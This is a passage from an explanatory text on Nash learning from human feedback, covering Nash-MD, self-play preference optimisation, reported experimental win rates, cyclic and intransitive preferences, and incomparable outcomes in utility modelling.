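Munos and colleagues' main algorithm is called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. In the version for language models, each update has four steps:

1. Form an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference policy.
2. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the opponent.
3. Ask the preference model how likely people are to prefer the first response. Subtract one half, and then subtract the KL charge.
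4. Use the result as the reward for the first response and update the policy.

A response with a 70% chance of winning scores 0.2 before the penalty is subtracted. If the policy only played against itself, it could cycle. Giving x too often makes z the best reply, giving z more often makes y the best reply, and giving y more often makes x the best reply again. In many such algorithms, only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of storage space.

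Munos and colleagues prove that their latest policy itself approaches the penalised Nash policy. After T updates, the KL divergence between the two is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates. The proof assumes exact preference probabilities and a policy that can set each response's probability freely, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

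They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large, a language model from Google, as the judge.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against two-stage RLHF |
|---|---|
| the current policy alone | 48.9% |
| blend with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy | 59.8% |
| blend with a weight of 0.375 | 56.1% |
| blend with a weight of 0.625 | 43.6% |
| the reference policy alone | 14.8% |

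The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others in the experiment. Training only against the reference policy worked badly, perhaps because that policy was too easy to beat. Even the weakest trained policy won about 94% of comparisons with it. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show that Nash learning is better than RLHF. Nash learning used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, so a difference in the models' quality could explain the results.

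The results contain a cycle. RLHF beat pure self-play 51.1% of the time, pure self-play beat a policy trained with a blend weight of 0.5 50.1% of the time, and that policy beat RLHF 50.1% of the time. With margins this small, the cycle could easily be due to chance.

### Self-play on simulated robots

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) aim for the same unbeaten policy, which they call the minimax winner. They prove that one player is enough to find it. The game is symmetric, so two players who start with the same policy and learn in the same way will always make the same changes.

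Swamy, Dann and colleagues' method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories. The agent produces a new trajectory, compares it with everything in the queue and uses its win rate as the reward. If it beats 30 of 40, the win rate is 0.75. SPO divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps and passes it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The equal split doesn't reflect which steps mattered, but they prove that it doesn't change which policies are best.

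Training a reward model does not always amount to finding a Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others, although it has been described that way. In the example about length, a is the Copeland winner, but the fitted reward is highest for b.

The experiments compared SPO with a reward model that the researchers kept updating throughout training.

| Simulated preferences | Result |
|---|---|
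| three groups whose combined preferences form a cycle over three options | SPO came very close to the unbeaten mixture, while the reward-model policy usually settled on one option |
| higher total reward always wins | SPO learned as fast as the reward model or faster |
| the same, with some answers reversed at random | SPO did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others |
| high reward, but with a limit on what the agent may earn in the last quarter | SPO consistently learned to earn more before the limit applied, while the reward model often struggled |

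The third row gives a reason to keep a learned model. SPO used each answer directly, while a reward model averages out errors over many answers. Swamy, Dann and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might also average out errors, but they didn't test one.

In another experiment, a four-legged robot walked on a plane, and each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it around a circle. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles. Averaged over training, its behaviour matches the unbeaten policy, which spreads its choices over all directions. But at any one moment the policy favoured a particular direction, so it still showed the circling that Nash-MD is meant to prevent.

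A program made every comparison in these experiments. If a person had to make 40 comparisons for each new trajectory, at four seconds each, judging one trajectory would take nearly three minutes. A preference model would save that time, but for language models the method still needs at least two responses to every prompt, while a reward model can score a single response.

Later work has mostly focused on the game itself. Raheja and Pochhi describe EGPO, an extragradient method whose latest policy also converges to the equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) builds on Nash learning with risk-sensitive games, in which a player cares about more than the average chance of winning.

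### How often do real preferences cycle?

A single person can produce a cycle by following a simple rule. Suppose someone takes the smoother of two routes unless it is more than five minutes slower. Three routes take 20, 24 and 28 minutes, and each slower route is smoother. This person prefers the 24-minute route to the 20-minute one and the 28-minute route to the 24-minute one, but the 20-minute route to the 28-minute one. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported cycles of this kind in experiments in 1969. Swamy, Dann and colleagues treat his work as evidence that people's preferences are intransitive, while Munos and colleagues more cautiously say that the question has long been studied.

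For groups, much of the argument that no utility function fits is theoretical. Liu, Long and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses lead to a majority cycle. They also prove that, in their model, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows, for any fixed number of raters of three or more.

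This theorem is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each response in the model has a positive weight, and each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses in proportion to their weights. The chance that a random rater puts response i above response j is then

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the two weights. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. If the weights all differ, the population has no majority cycle, and the cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel about a great many responses. The theorem therefore shows that a few raters' votes will almost always contain cycles, not that the population's preferences do. Liu, Long and colleagues do cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found a cycle in real data.

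*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a large set of comparisons between long answers to questions, also tests language models as judges. It reports cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. If every set of three answers counts as a test, tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their inconsistencies may differ from people's. But developers also use language models to supply comparisons, so cycles in a model's judgements can enter the training data even if people's preferences have none.

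*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a general preference model on artificial cyclic data. It builds the cycles from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, changing which quality decides the preference from one pair to the next. The test can show that a model can learn cycles, but not that cycles are common in practice.

### Noise, missing context or a real cycle?

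Statisticians often treat cycles in one person's preferences as mistakes. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017), which studies judgements of how human different sounds are, assumes that each listener has a consistent ranking and sometimes reports a pair the wrong way round. One version of its model gives every pair the same chance of error, and the other makes errors more likely when two sounds are close in the ranking. *BayesMallows* (2019) adds that people may change their minds while researchers are collecting the data.

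Repeating the questions can help separate noise from a real cycle. If z beat x only by chance, more answers should reverse the result or bring it close to a tie. The route-chooser with the five-minute rule would give the same cyclic answers every time.

Repeating the comparisons doesn't supply missing context. If the three people in the first example answer anonymously, their cycle will remain however often they answer. It disappears once the model's input includes who is answering, because each person is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues similarly that a language model's repeated choices can form a cycle when pooled, even though they come from a mixture of consistent orderings.

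Recovering the separate orderings isn't always possible. If answers are split evenly between two responses, the population may contain two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or everyone may be undecided. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of people who made them, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

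Even perfect knowledge of each group's preferences helps only if the policy can act differently for each group. A language model with information about its user's tastes can give each group a different answer, so a separate utility function for each group may be enough. But a van carrying all three people can take only one route, so their preferences still conflict.

Preferences may also be only partly cyclic. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences into a part that scores can explain and a part that runs in cycles. The example about length can be split the same way, using how far each win rate is above 50%. Scores of 3.3 for a, 13.3 for b and −16.7 for c explain part of the results, and the rest is an advantage of 15 percentage points for a over b, b over c and c over a. The majorities contain no cycle, because a's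 higher score outweighs c's advantage when the two are compared. But the cyclic part is large enough to make the Bradley–Terry model rank the wrong answer first.

### Outcomes that nobody can rank

Incomparable outcomes cause a different problem. In the cancer simulation, Fürnkranz and colleagues declined to rank a treatment with low toxicity and a large tumour against one with high toxicity and a small tumour. A utility function must rank one above the other or assign them equal value. Many utility functions can still fit every preference the doctors state, but they order the incomparable treatments differently.

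A vector-valued utility avoids this by giving each outcome a list of numbers, such as one for low toxicity and one for a small tumour. One outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good on every number and better on at least one. Treatments scored (3, 1) and (1, 3) are then incomparable, while (3, 2) is better than (3, 1). The agent can discard every policy that is worse than another, but several will usually remain. To choose between them, somebody still has to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, but they can do this after seeing what is achievable.

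Other rules for comparing the lists allow other kinds of preference. If we compare the first numbers and use the second only to break ties, we can represent the preferences of Debreu's safety-first expert, which is impossible with a single number. Lists can also represent a cycle. If (u₁, u₂) beats (v₁, v₂) when u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ is positive, then (1, 0) beats (0, 1), (0, 1) beats (−1, −1), and (−1, −1) beats (1, 0).

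The preference models in Nash learning can't represent incomparability either, because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) must add up to 1. But recording an incomparable pair as 50% does less harm to a Nash policy than to a utility function. Suppose treatments x and y are incomparable, and x⁺ is a slightly better version of x that is also incomparable with y. Doctors always prefer x⁺ to x, and the other two pairs are recorded as 50%. The win probabilities add up to 1.5 for x⁺, 1 for y and 0.5 for x. A fitted Bradley–Terry utility therefore ranks x⁺ above y and y above x, although nobody expressed either preference.

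Without a penalty, the Nash policy never gives x, since x⁺ beats it. Any mixture of x⁺ and y is unbeaten, so the choice between these two incomparable treatments stays open. With a KL penalty, the reference policy helps settle it, so a clinic's existing habits would influence a decision that its doctors had declined to make.
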